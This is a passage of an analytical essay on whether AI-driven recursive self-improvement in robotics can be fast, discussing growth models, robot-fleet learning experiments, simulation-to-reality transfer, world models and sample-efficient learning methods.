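The production function above holds the division between digital and physical work fixed. If AI keeps taking over tasks that used to need people or robots, fewer tasks depend on the scarce input.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result, provided that automation advances fast enough.

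If every sector automates the same share of its tasks, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13%, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by the same economists. Their calculation uses labour's share of the economy, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks automated. It does not include how well tasks substitute for one another, so it probably assumes fairly mild bottlenecks. The column also finds that automating hardware research has an outsized effect, because returns there have diminished much less than elsewhere.

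How fast output grows depends on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated. If σ is 0.3 and AI can do unlimited amounts of every automated task, output rises 1.35-fold each time the share of tasks left to automate halves. It rises 2.7-fold if the people or robots freed from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. In that case, output would grow 2.7-fold a year if the remaining share halved every year, even though some bottleneck remained throughout. If the share halved every ten years, output would grow by about 10% a year.

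Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the list to shrink slowly. They treat tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so the scarcest task holds back total output. If AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, which is the share they give for cognitive labour, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth. If AI did 95% infinitely well and could never do the rest, output would be 3.6 times as high, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

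In two simulations, AI automates both production and research. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the estimated gap for US private business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

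The slow result depends on two uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on the gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their model also assumes that people improve at their remaining tasks by only 0.5% a year. That is probably too pessimistic when the weak link is a robot, since Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times for robot efficiency imply improvement of 19% to 100% a year.

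However, the six-year singularity depends on automation that hasn't happened yet, and Ord's theorem also applies to it. The growth models that Ord criticises treat time as continuous, so nothing in them has to wait for a trial or a training run to finish. If each turn of the improvement loop took some minimum time, the same forces could produce extremely fast growth but not a singularity.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links, the steps that hold back a whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such links.

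How much a slow step holds back the rest also depends on how AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from how much it gets done per unit of computing. A model that tracks only the second implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher in the field. The paper calls that implausible. In robotics, if an AI can't tell whether a connector has seated properly, someone would still have to check, even with a million more copies of that AI.

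The two economic results are more similar than their headline conclusions suggest. In both, growth can become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly, but a few tasks that are hard to automate can delay it. The main difference is the predicted speed of automation, and seventy years of American business data is weak evidence for how fast physical research will be automated.

### Capability that exists but cannot yet run

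A shortage of hardware can limit how much people can use an AI without slowing the research that improves it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps these effects apart. The paper first asks whether an improvement leads to more improvement in the next cycle, using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (χ × a) / h

Here a is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain which survives testing, training and integration into the next system. The denominator h, which Burtsev writes as σ, is how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle. In robotics, a revision that works in simulation but fails on a real robot arm would lower χ.

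The delay before an improvement feeds back into research limits the speed of self-improvement, but doesn't change whether R is above 1. However fast the rest of the research goes, the extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per delay. If R is 1.5, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year with a half-year delay, but only 1.22 a year with a two-year delay, which might be realistic if each cycle needed a new robot body. Waiting slows the compounding without stopping it in both Burtsev's model and Ord's, although the two are built quite differently.

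Burtsev then separates the capability that software has reached from the capability that existing infrastructure can run. In one illustrative scenario, software goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in 11.8 years. The more advanced system needs 100 times as much computing as the human-level one, and the available computing grows by about 28% a year. If eight times the computing that the human-level system needs is available when its software is ready, hardware never causes a delay. With twice as much, the formulas imply that the advanced system can't run until nearly four years after its software is ready. With three quarters as much, the human-level system is delayed by more than a year and the advanced one by nearly eight. These inputs are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, so the delays aren't forecasts.

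The distinction between improving software and deploying it also applies to robots. In a world with only 100,000 humanoids, software could become good enough to run ten million, but it would do little physical work with so few. If the software still learns mostly from robots at work, the shortage would also slow its improvement. Burtsev makes a similar point about computing, which can strengthen or shorten the research loop as well as limit deployment.

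### Observations that would separate the models

The theory alone isn't enough to predict how fast embodied AI will improve, because nobody has good values for σ or the minimum turn time in robotics, though labs could measure both.

The most direct test would be to give a robotics lab much more AI research labour while keeping its robots the same, and count confirmed improvements per robot-hour. If research labour and robot time are strong complements, the count would soon stop rising. If it kept rising, the extra labour would be getting more out of each trial, and the number of robots would be a poor guide to the pace of improvement. The lab would have to decide in advance what counts as a confirmed improvement, since the easiest way to raise the count is to check less carefully.

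Spending offers a second clue to whether digital and physical inputs are complements. In the example where half of costs are physical, a 1,000-fold rise in digital input raises the physical part's share of total value to 68% if σ is 0.9, and to 99.9% if σ is 0.5. So if AI labour becomes abundant and a lab's budget shifts towards robots, technicians and test sites, the inputs are complements. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Chips hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and a robotics company would need to include robot time as well.

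Measuring how long each generation takes would test Ord's account. Forethought's paper suggests requiring leading labs to report these times. For robots, the reports would be more useful if they separated computing, physical trials and waiting. If the total time keeps falling while the physical part stays constant, the loop will speed up until it reaches the limit set by the physical part, and the reports would show roughly when. If the physical part grows as robots become more reliable, the straight-line case above is the better model.

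One could distinguish the future Davidson and colleagues describe from the one Jones and Tonetti describe by tracking how quickly the list of tasks that still need a person or a real robot shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests measuring this by comparing the growth rate of each kind of AI improvement with that of research inputs.

A steep benchmark curve would be weak evidence that R is above 1. Burtsev points out that a large research budget can produce rapid progress with R below 1, while a loop that has only just passed 1 can look like ordinary progress. Nor can any finite stretch of data prove or rule out that growth is heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity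 in a finite time. The length of each turn of the loop, and what it consists of, is therefore more informative than the height of the curve.

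## Whether more robots can make up for slow trials

A lab that can't shorten its physical trials can run many of them at once. If 300 attempts at folding a shirt take one robot 17 hours, 300 robots could in principle finish them in the time one attempt takes. Several groups tested this idea in 2026, with fleets of up to 96 robots.

### Eight robots and eight coding agents

In *ENPIRE*, the project in which coding agents rewrite a robot's training code, Xiao and colleagues set up eight identical stations. Each had two robot arms, several cameras, a graphics processor and its own coding agent. People took part in only the first of two stages.

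In that stage, the agents built the automatic resets and checks and set limits on where the arms could move. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and commented on the results. For pin insertion, the agents developed a check that combined the camera's view of the pin and hole, the pin's depth and the force on the gripper. The reset program held the pin just above a hole, so the robots spent their trials on the hardest part.

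In the second stage, the agents could no longer change the resets or the judging. Each started from the same training code and tried an idea on its own robot. The agents shared their code through Git, a system for tracking and merging changes, so one agent could copy whatever had worked at another station.

Going from one robot to eight cut the time to master Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block onto a target) from roughly five hours to two, and the time to master pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The standard for mastery is lenient, because the 99% success rate that Xiao and colleagues report allows the robot up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of single tries would score 99%. They aren't independent, since the robot sees each failure before it tries again, and recovering from a failure is a useful skill. But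 a factory that needs the pin in on the first try would need to know the success rate for first tries.

Real robots were also much harder to work with than simulated ones. In one test, the agents had to solve Push-T by writing control programs, without training a neural network. All three agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code) succeeded in simulation, two of them within about two hours. On the physical robots, two of the three failed. The simulator behaves consistently, but on a real robot friction and the arm's response vary from trial to trial. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the same test might go better now. Still, extra robots would only have given the two failing agents more evidence, which might not have led them to better ideas.

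### Why eight robots were not eight times as fast

The speed-up was about 2.5 times on Push-T and at least 2.25 times on pin insertion. One reason it wasn't larger is that each robot spent more of its time idle as the fleet grew, waiting while its agent read the work of more peers.

Every agent had instructions to keep watching the others' code. If each agent reads the work of all the others, four agents do 12 readings per round of updates and eight agents do 56, so doubling the fleet increases the reading almost fivefold. This fits the agents' use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. As the fleet grew, the total number of tokens needed to get a working policy rose much faster than the time needed fell.

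Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of where this leads. Suppose a share s of the one-robot time is strictly serial, and the rest divides evenly among N robots. The speed-up is then

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If eight robots are 2.5 times as fast as one, the serial share of the work, s, must be about 31%. In that case, no fleet could be more than about 3.2 times as fast as one robot, and Push-T would take at least an hour and a half. The same calculation for pin insertion gives a serial share of up to 37% and a maximum speedup of about 2.7 times.

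This is an illustration rather than a measured limit, because the agents were searching over different ideas instead of dividing up a fixed list of work. In one pin-insertion run, the team came up with more than 70 ideas, and a few produced most of the progress. The best, which kept the policy close to its training examples while it learned from reward, raised success by 10.8 percentage points. Two later refinements added about one point each. A team might find the big idea early or late, which would change its finishing time even if the serial share stayed the same. Amdahl's law also leaves out coordination work, which grows with the fleet. With enough agents reading each other's code, adding another robot could slow the whole team down.

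Another experiment shows how unstable the calculation is. *SOP* (Pan et al., 2026) timed how long fleets of robots took to reach 80% success at restocking grocery shelves. All the robots fed one shared policy, and people stepped in to correct mistakes. One robot took 174 minutes, two took 127 and four took 72. The two-robot time implies a serial share of 46% and a maximum speedup of 2.2 times, but four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, which implies a serial share of 22%. *SOP* calls this scaling near-linear, which seems generous for the fleet of four, though going from two robots to four cut the time by 43%. With only one time for each fleet size, much of the difference between the two estimates of the serial share may be noise.

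In the work by Xiao and colleagues, much of the serial time seems to be the agents' reading and thinking, which faster AI would shorten. If this were true of all the serial time in the Push-T example and the agents became ten times as fast, eight robots would finish in about 35 minutes instead of two hours. Letting one agent run several robots might also help, since there would be fewer agents to keep up with. So the robots in this experiment were often waiting for the software, the opposite of what we would expect if physical trials set the pace.

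### Ninety-six robots and one policy

Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, instead had a much larger fleet of up to 96 robots practise the same task and train one shared policy. People had fixed the learning procedure in advance. The starting policy came from human demonstrations and corrections, and after that the robots learned only from their own attempts.

The policy learned to copy successful attempts. When an attempt failed, a program took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and found the ten most similar stretches in the successful attempts. The policy then trained on those stretches more often. For example, if one robot knocked over the lid of a box, the shared policy would train more on moments when other robots had placed the lid properly.

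The longest task, packing a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and closing the lid, takes two to three minutes. Practice with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots not used in training. Six people operating the robots by remote control averaged 75%. Final success rates across the study's five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%.

The 96-robot run took one working day and produced 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. On average, a fault interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the control software restarted the affected robot and left the others running. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records to estimate how many attempts other designs would have allowed. Stopping every robot for ten minutes after each fault would have allowed only 74% as many attempts. Making every robot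 finish an attempt before each policy update would have allowed 33% as many, mostly because some robots took much longer than others.

Stopping the whole fleet after every fault wastes more working time as the fleet grows, because a larger fleet has more faults and each one idles more robots. In one model, a fleet of 1,024 robots that stopped for ten minutes after each fault would be available only 17% of the time. Large fleets are practical only if the other robots can keep working when one has a fault.

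The 1.3% covers only faults. At a typical moment, 65 of the 96 robots were moving, and only about one of the other 31 had a fault. Most of the other idle robots were probably waiting for a person, because people reset every scene and labelled every attempt as a success or a failure. The site ran 24 attempts a minute, so people had to label one every two and a half seconds on average. The whole fleet stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch.

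This system would be at L0 on the scale by Zhou and colleagues because it relies on human labels, no matter how good the resulting policy is. Xiao and colleagues automated resets and verdicts, but only for a few narrow tasks on eight robots. Neither project shows that automatic resets and verdicts would work reliably across a fleet of 96.

### What each added robot was worth

Yu and colleagues also trained policies with smaller fleets, with each robot collecting data for the same length of time. The comparison therefore shows what more data is worth. It doesn't show how much sooner a larger fleet would reach a given level. These are the results for packing the phone:

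| Robots | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials | Percentage points gained per added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% | 25 | – |
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 | – |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 | 0.08 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 | 0.10 |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes didn't cover enough of the situations in which the policy failed. Stool assembly also got worse with eight robots and improved with sixteen. Plugging in a phone charger improved with only four robots, while flower arranging had little room to improve because the starting policy already succeeded 98.3% of the time.

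Each added robot raised the success rate by five points at first, but by only about a tenth of a point beyond 32 robots. The number of attempts per failure, however, rose roughly in proportion to the fleet. The policy failed about once in 2 attempts after practice with four robots, once in 7.5 with sixteen and once in 60 with 96. The last figure is based on only two failures, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure in 17 attempts to one in 200.

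If the proportion held, a lab could halve its failure rate by doubling its fleet or, perhaps, by running the same fleet for twice as long. This is a larger improvement than the flattening success rate suggests. But even to keep halving failures at a steady pace, the lab would have to keep doubling its fleet, which depends on how many robots anyone can build.

Extra time may not fully substitute for extra robots, either. Four robots would need to run nonstop for about a week to collect as many attempts as the 96 did in a day, and those attempts would all come from the same four machines. In an earlier stage of the study, training on human corrections from one robot cut the policy's success on the phone-charging task from 15.8% to 0.8% when other robots ran it. Yu and colleagues think the policy may have adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Unlike extra hours on one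 machine, a varied fleet guards against this.

Learning from human corrections also stopped improving sooner as the fleet grew. At stool assembly, it reached 80% with both four and eight robots, but only 63.3% with sixteen. One possible reason is that people can't watch that many robots closely enough to step in at the right moments.

A fleet can also divide its robots among several tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. The policy averaged 95% success, typically after a few hours of practice, with people occasionally stepping in. Such a fleet could help with recursive self-improvement, because the test proposed by Zhou and colleagues requires a revised learning procedure to work across tasks, and a fleet can try it on several at once.

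### When more practice data stops helping

In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) found much smaller returns. They trained policies on human demonstrations, let the robots practise alone and added the successful attempts to the training data. The study covered two real and five simulated tasks, with over 100 hours of autonomous collection and more than 10,000 evaluation trials on real robots.

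The added data typically raised performance by 10 to 20%, and the gains usually levelled off with more data. On a few tasks, the extra data slightly reduced success. Repeating the cycle two to four times helped in some cases, but progress mostly flattened after the first gains, and on one simulated task the policy got worse. A few extra human demonstrations repeatedly helped more than autonomous data did, even when there was ten times as much autonomous data.

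A likely reason is that successful attempts come mostly from situations the policy can already handle. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem with their grasping robot example, in which the robot might keep collecting grasps it already makes well. A larger fleet would collect those same grasps faster.

These results conflict with those of Yu and colleagues less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues also tried simple copying, which meant training on successful attempts without searching for the ones most relevant to recent failures. With 16 robots, success at packing the phone then fell to 64.2%, below both the starting policy and what eight robots achieved with the search. Simple copying therefore failed here too, and choosing data better helped more than doubling the number of robots.

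That comparison covers only one task, though, and may not generalise. Mirchandani and colleagues tried giving more weight to unfamiliar situations and got inconsistent results. Gathering new successes from starting positions where the robot had failed before worked no better than gathering them at random, although human demonstrations from those positions did help. However, Mirchandani and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas Yu and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may well make better use of a robot's own attempts.

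Pan and colleagues give further evidence that the choice of data matters more than the amount. Adding 80 hours of recorded human demonstrations raised one policy's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80%. The corrections came from situations where the policy was going wrong, which nobody could have identified in advance.

Mirchandani and colleagues' work on harder tasks suggests that large fleets could also run into practical problems. They had hoped to study laundry, but narrowed this to folding a sock, then to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, and finally settled on rigid objects. An automatic judge for the sock task still made errors 10 to 20% of the time after training on 700 hand-labelled attempts. The mitt got stuck or fell out of reach about once in every 100 attempts, until the researchers tied a string to it so the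 robot could pull it back. One robot with that problem would need help only occasionally, but a fleet making 24 attempts a minute would need it about every four minutes.

### What a fleet can do in parallel

Testing a finished policy is the easiest work to divide among robots, because the trials don't depend on one another. Confirming an improvement in success rate from 99% to 99.5% takes about 9,400 trials. A typical cycle in the phone-packing run took about four minutes, so at that pace one robot would need nearly four weeks and the whole fleet would need six and a half hours. The lab would have to run both versions on the same robots, because some robots in that fleet succeeded in most of their attempts and others failed in most of theirs. If one version got more of the better robots, that could easily hide a difference of half a percentage point.

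Data collection scales almost as well, provided there are enough people or reliable automatic resets. Revising the learning procedure scales less well because each revision may depend on the results of the last. Suppose a project needs ten revisions in a row, each with 300 one-minute attempts followed by an hour of retraining and analysis. One robot would take 60 hours. With 300 robots, each round of attempts would take one minute instead of five hours, but the whole project would still take a little over ten hours, making it only about six times as fast.

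More robots beyond that would help only if the lab tested several revisions at once, as Xiao and colleagues did. That makes each round more likely to find a good revision, so the project may need fewer rounds, but each round still has to finish before the next can start. In the terms of Ord's theorem, a fleet can reduce the generation time towards a minimum, which is the length of one attempt plus the time for the computing that follows it.

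A lab could also divide its fleet to build up the record of past revisions that recursive self-improvement needs. With 96 robots, it could compare 24 learning procedures at a time on four robots each, but the phone-packing results suggest that four robots are too few. The procedure that eventually reached 98.3% made the policy much worse when only four robots used it, so a lab that judged it on four robots would have rejected it. The smallest fleet that showed a benefit on that task had 16 robots, and with groups of that size the lab could compare only six procedures at once. The lab could instead run each comparison for longer on a small fleet, but then the record would grow more slowly.

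Tests of wear and endurance benefit least from extra robots. Pan and colleagues ran their laundry-folding and box-assembly robots for more than 36 hours, compared with the three hours they allowed for training, and saw no decline. Running 36 robots for an hour each would not have shown whether a robot declines over 36 hours of use.

Short parallel trials can also hide slow changes. When Mirchandani and colleagues ran one unchanged policy on the oven mitt for several hundred attempts in a day, the policy's success rate fell significantly, then recovered after the mitt had sat unused for several hours. They suspect that constant handling gradually bent the mitt out of shape. If they had divided the same attempts among sixty fresh mitts, they would probably have missed the effect.

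Grippers and gears can take a long time to wear out. To learn how a gripper behaves after 1,000 hours of work, engineers have to run it continuously for about six weeks. Testing a hundred grippers at once would make the result more precise, but the test would take just as long. Engineers can sometimes age a part faster by running it harder, if they know which stresses wear it out.

A lab can keep improving its software while an endurance test runs, so these tests probably delay the release of a new robot body more than they delay learning on an existing one. The exception is a policy that must handle worn parts, because robots can't practise with a worn gripper until one is available.

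## Whether simulation and better learning methods can replace physical trials

A lab can try to reduce the number of physical trials it needs instead of adding robots. Robots can practise in a physics simulator or inside a world model learned from recordings, and better learning methods can help them learn more from each real attempt. If most trials ran on computers, the robot-learning loop would be nearly as fast as the software loop.

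### How a robot trains in simulation

A simulator uses a description of the robot, including the mass of each part and the strength of each motor, to calculate how the robot moves after each command. One graphics processor can run thousands of copies of the simulated robot at once. Each copy tries the current policy, the simulator scores the attempts, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from all the results. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 copies would provide 1,000 robot-hours of practice in 15 minutes, which would take one physical robot about six weeks of nonstop operation.

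Simulated physics never matches reality exactly, and a policy may come to depend on details that exist only in the simulator. The resulting drop in performance on a physical robot is the simulation-to-reality gap. To reduce it, engineers usually randomise the physics, so that each copy has slightly different friction, masses and motor delays. Write ξ for one such set of values and R(π, ξ) for the score that policy π gets with them. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average:

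J(π) = average of R(π, ξ) over all ξ in the chosen range

A policy that can walk in simulation with heavy or light legs, on slippery or rough floors, will probably walk on a real floor if the real conditions fall within the simulated range. Widening the range makes that more likely, but training takes longer and the policy may become overcautious.

Language models have taken over part of this engineering. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote the program that scores the robot's attempts, then revised it after reading the training results. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that Eureka's scoring programs beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In DrEureka (2024), the model also chose the randomisation ranges. The results matched human-designed setups, and a four-legged robot learned to balance on a yoga ball. So AI was already revising part of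 a robot's learning procedure with nearly all the trials run in simulation. Neither system was recursive, though, because the search that produced the revisions stayed the same.

### Walking transfers more easily than handling objects

The fastest training results are for walking. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained simulated humanoids for 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics processor, with rough ground, random pushes and varied physics. The policies worked on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. A G1 also performed a dance of more than two minutes, using a policy trained on four graphics processors. These hardware runs show that the policies can work, but they are demonstrations and don't give a success rate.

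Fast training in simulation doesn't eliminate the need for physical trials. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which engineers run the policy on a robot, find an error in the simulation, correct it and train again until the policy is reliable. When training takes 15 minutes, testing the robot and diagnosing errors probably take most of the time in each cycle.

More complicated movements also need far more computing. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) reports that training one humanoid to pick up and carry objects took about 140 hours on the same model of graphics processor. That is 560 times as long as the walking policy took, although the learning algorithm was also different.

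Manipulation has improved a lot but still transfers less reliably from simulation to real robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) used 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with several robots to train policies that handled unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places on two kinds of real robot, with no real-world training. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle has been a lack of large and varied simulations, more than any gap that simulation can't close.

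*Zero-HLM* (2026) compares simulated and real data directly, on three tasks in which a humanoid walks and handles objects:

| Training data per task | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated demonstrations | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated demonstrations | 66.7% |

In this study, a simulated demonstration was nearly as useful as a real one, and a lab can produce more of them without using the robot. The advantage of the larger simulated set grew when the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects. Policies trained on that set then succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for those trained on real demonstrations.

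Other results are weaker. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), training on about 800 synthetic demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 35% on real robots. Even a 66.7% success rate would be too low for most factory jobs. Progress may continue, since *SimScale* (2026) started from one human demonstration and its policies kept improving as it added automatically built objects and simulated movements.

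Simulation may save the most physical trials when some real practice follows it. He and Xu describe RCAN, a 2019 grasping system that succeeded 70% of the time after training only in simulation. After it also trained on 5,000 real grasps, its success rate rose to 91%, comparable to that of an earlier system trained on 580,000 real grasps. Simulation therefore replaced more than 99% of the physical attempts, at least for grasping.

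### What simulators get wrong

Walking mostly involves feet on firm ground, and a robot can correct a small error at the next step. But handling objects often depends on small details of contact. When two hard surfaces meet, the force between them rises from zero to a large value within a fraction of a millimetre, so a tiny error in position causes a large error in force. The result also depends on surface texture too fine for robot description files to record.

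A small error in simulated friction can change whether a grasp holds. A gripper that squeezes an object with 10 newtons from each side can support 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, the limit is 10 newtons, and the gripper can hold a 900-gram object, which weighs about 8.8 newtons. If μ is 0.4, the limit is 8 newtons and the object slips. Soft materials are also harder to model than rigid ones. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but describing a crumpled shirt may take thousands, and the shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

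He and Xu use an inequality from the theory of classifiers to explain why randomisation can't fix everything:

real error ≤ simulated error + ½ × mismatch + λ*

The mismatch measures how much the simulated and real data differ, and λ* is the smallest combined error that any single predictor could have in both settings. Randomisation can reduce the mismatch by covering more of the conditions a robot will meet. But if the simulator leaves out part of what a fingertip feels, the same sensor reading might require a firmer grip in reality and no change in simulation, so no single policy would do well in both. He and Xu expect this conflict to be the main difficulty with touch. They present the inequality only as an analogy, since a robot's errors change what it senses next. Nobody has run a controlled comparison between touch and vision.

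Engineers can use real measurements to correct the simulator. For one four-legged robot, randomisation wasn't enough until researchers also improved the model of its motors. For another, researchers replaced the motor equations with a neural network trained on data from the real motors. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the robot immediately, even for getting up after a fall. Each correction takes some robot time, but researchers can reuse it in every later training run.

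Wear is harder to simulate. Every simulated run starts with a new gripper unless engineers write a rule for how grippers age, and they need endurance tests on real grippers to write that rule. Ordinary variation between trials can also cause problems, as the coding agents in *ENPIRE* found when control programs that worked in simulation failed on physical arms.

### World models learned from recordings

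With a learned world model, engineers don't have to write the physics by hand. The model is usually a video generator that takes camera images and a planned movement and produces the images that should follow. A policy can practise on this generated video much as it would in a simulator. The model can learn how a towel folds without equations for cloth, but it first needs recordings of real towels.

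Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) got those recordings in *PlayWorld* by letting a robot play. A vision-language model proposed something to try based on the scene, and an existing policy attempted it, often clumsily. The system could run for up to eight hours without a person, and it collected 30 hours of play with blocks, a towel and a few small objects. The clumsy attempts were useful because models trained on human demonstrations, which were mostly successful, often showed a grasp working when the real one would have failed.

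Yin and colleagues then compared the success rates of 18 policies in the world model and on the real robot, and found a correlation of 0.88. They also used reinforcement learning to train policies for two tasks entirely inside the model, and real success rates rose by up to 65%. When they did the same in a model trained on demonstrations, the policy exploited the model's mistakes and its real success rate fell.

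This is strong evidence that a world model can separate good policies from bad ones, at least for objects in its training data. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because each policy had only 20 real trials. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 17%.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models generate outcomes with the right probabilities. It uses nine scenes with known probabilities, including a die roll, a card draw and a ball falling through rows of pegs. Six video models each generated 32 videos of every scene from the same starting image. In 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, the outcome frequencies differed significantly from the true probabilities. With so few videos, the test detects only large errors, so the other 16 may be wrong as well.

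The models usually produced a few outcomes too often. In the most extreme case, every die rolled by Google's Veo 3.1 landed on the same face. On the peg board, most models put the ball in the middle bins too often. Performance varied by scene, and some models came close to even odds when a person had to turn left or right.

These were general video models, not models trained on a robot's own experience, and Yin and colleagues found that *PlayWorld* reproduced the mix of real failures fairly well. But the same fault would be serious in a robot's world model. If a plug jams in 2% of real attempts and the model always shows the most common outcome, every imagined attempt succeeds. A policy trained in that model would never practise freeing a jammed plug, and a lab testing the policy there would find no failures.

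### Learning more from each real attempt

Better learning methods have also cut practice time on real robots. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained an arm to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a computer's port. Training began with 20 demonstrations, and people intervened when the arm went wrong. Their method reached 99% success within 30 minutes. HIL-SERL, a 2024 method that also learns from both reward and human corrections, took about five hours to reach 100% in the same setup.

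The new method differs in how it uses the recorded attempts. A second network learns to rate short sequences of movements by how the attempts containing them turned out, so a human correction that led to success gets full credit. The policy then compares its own proposed movement with a recorded one and imitates whichever has the higher rating. Early on, that is often the human correction, but as the policy improves, it is more often the policy's own movement.

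The size of the gain is uncertain. Wang and Wang tested one real task, and each of the six methods they compared has exactly the same peak success rate on it as on a simulated peg-insertion task, which is an odd coincidence. Other studies also suggest a gain. Luo and colleagues report that ConRFT, which fine-tunes a pretrained policy, averaged a 96.3% success rate on eight real tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), robots passed a 90% success rate after 40 to 90 minutes by learning small corrections to an existing policy.

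Much of this speed comes from human help. In an hour of learning to put a plug in a hole, the *HiL-ResRL* robot triggered two emergency stops with human help and 15 without it. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs less help. It inserted a USB plug in 50 of 50 tests. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, started with 20 demonstrations and succeeded in 20 of 50 tests after the same training time.

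Results also depend heavily on the task and setup. HIL-SERL mastered USB insertion in Wang and Wang's experiment, but failed all ten USB trials in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), where it started from two hours of human demonstrations. That paper's own method averaged a 53.3% success rate across three kinds of plug. In *Res-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL did well on rigid parts but never learned either of two cable tasks. The new method in *Res-HIL* had high success rates on all five tasks, so robots can learn to handle soft objects, but a half-hour result for one plug isn't a good guide to how training on them will go.

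Easy tasks have room for only a few more tenfold gains. If an attempt takes 15 seconds, half an hour allows 120 attempts. Another tenfold gain would cut that to 12, and one more would cut it to about one. A robot that succeeds on nearly its first try must already have learned how the task works, so further gains would have to come from earlier training, in simulation or on other tasks. Harder tasks have much more room for improvement.

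Rare failures also limit how far better learning methods can replace physical trials. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts, at 15 seconds per attempt, needs roughly four hours to produce a single failure. No method can learn from a failure that hasn't happened. Engineers can provoke some failures deliberately, though, and a simulator can replay a failure many times after a robot has recorded it.

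### Carrying lessons from one round to the next

An AI agent may also need fewer attempts if it can reason about its earlier ones. *PhysRSI-eval* tests this on 18 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems up to 17 rounds per task. After each attempt, a system could revise a folder of notes, code and tools, but its model weights stayed fixed.

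GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, even though Sol had scored higher on two standard coding tests. Better coding alone therefore doesn't make a model good at learning from physical feedback.

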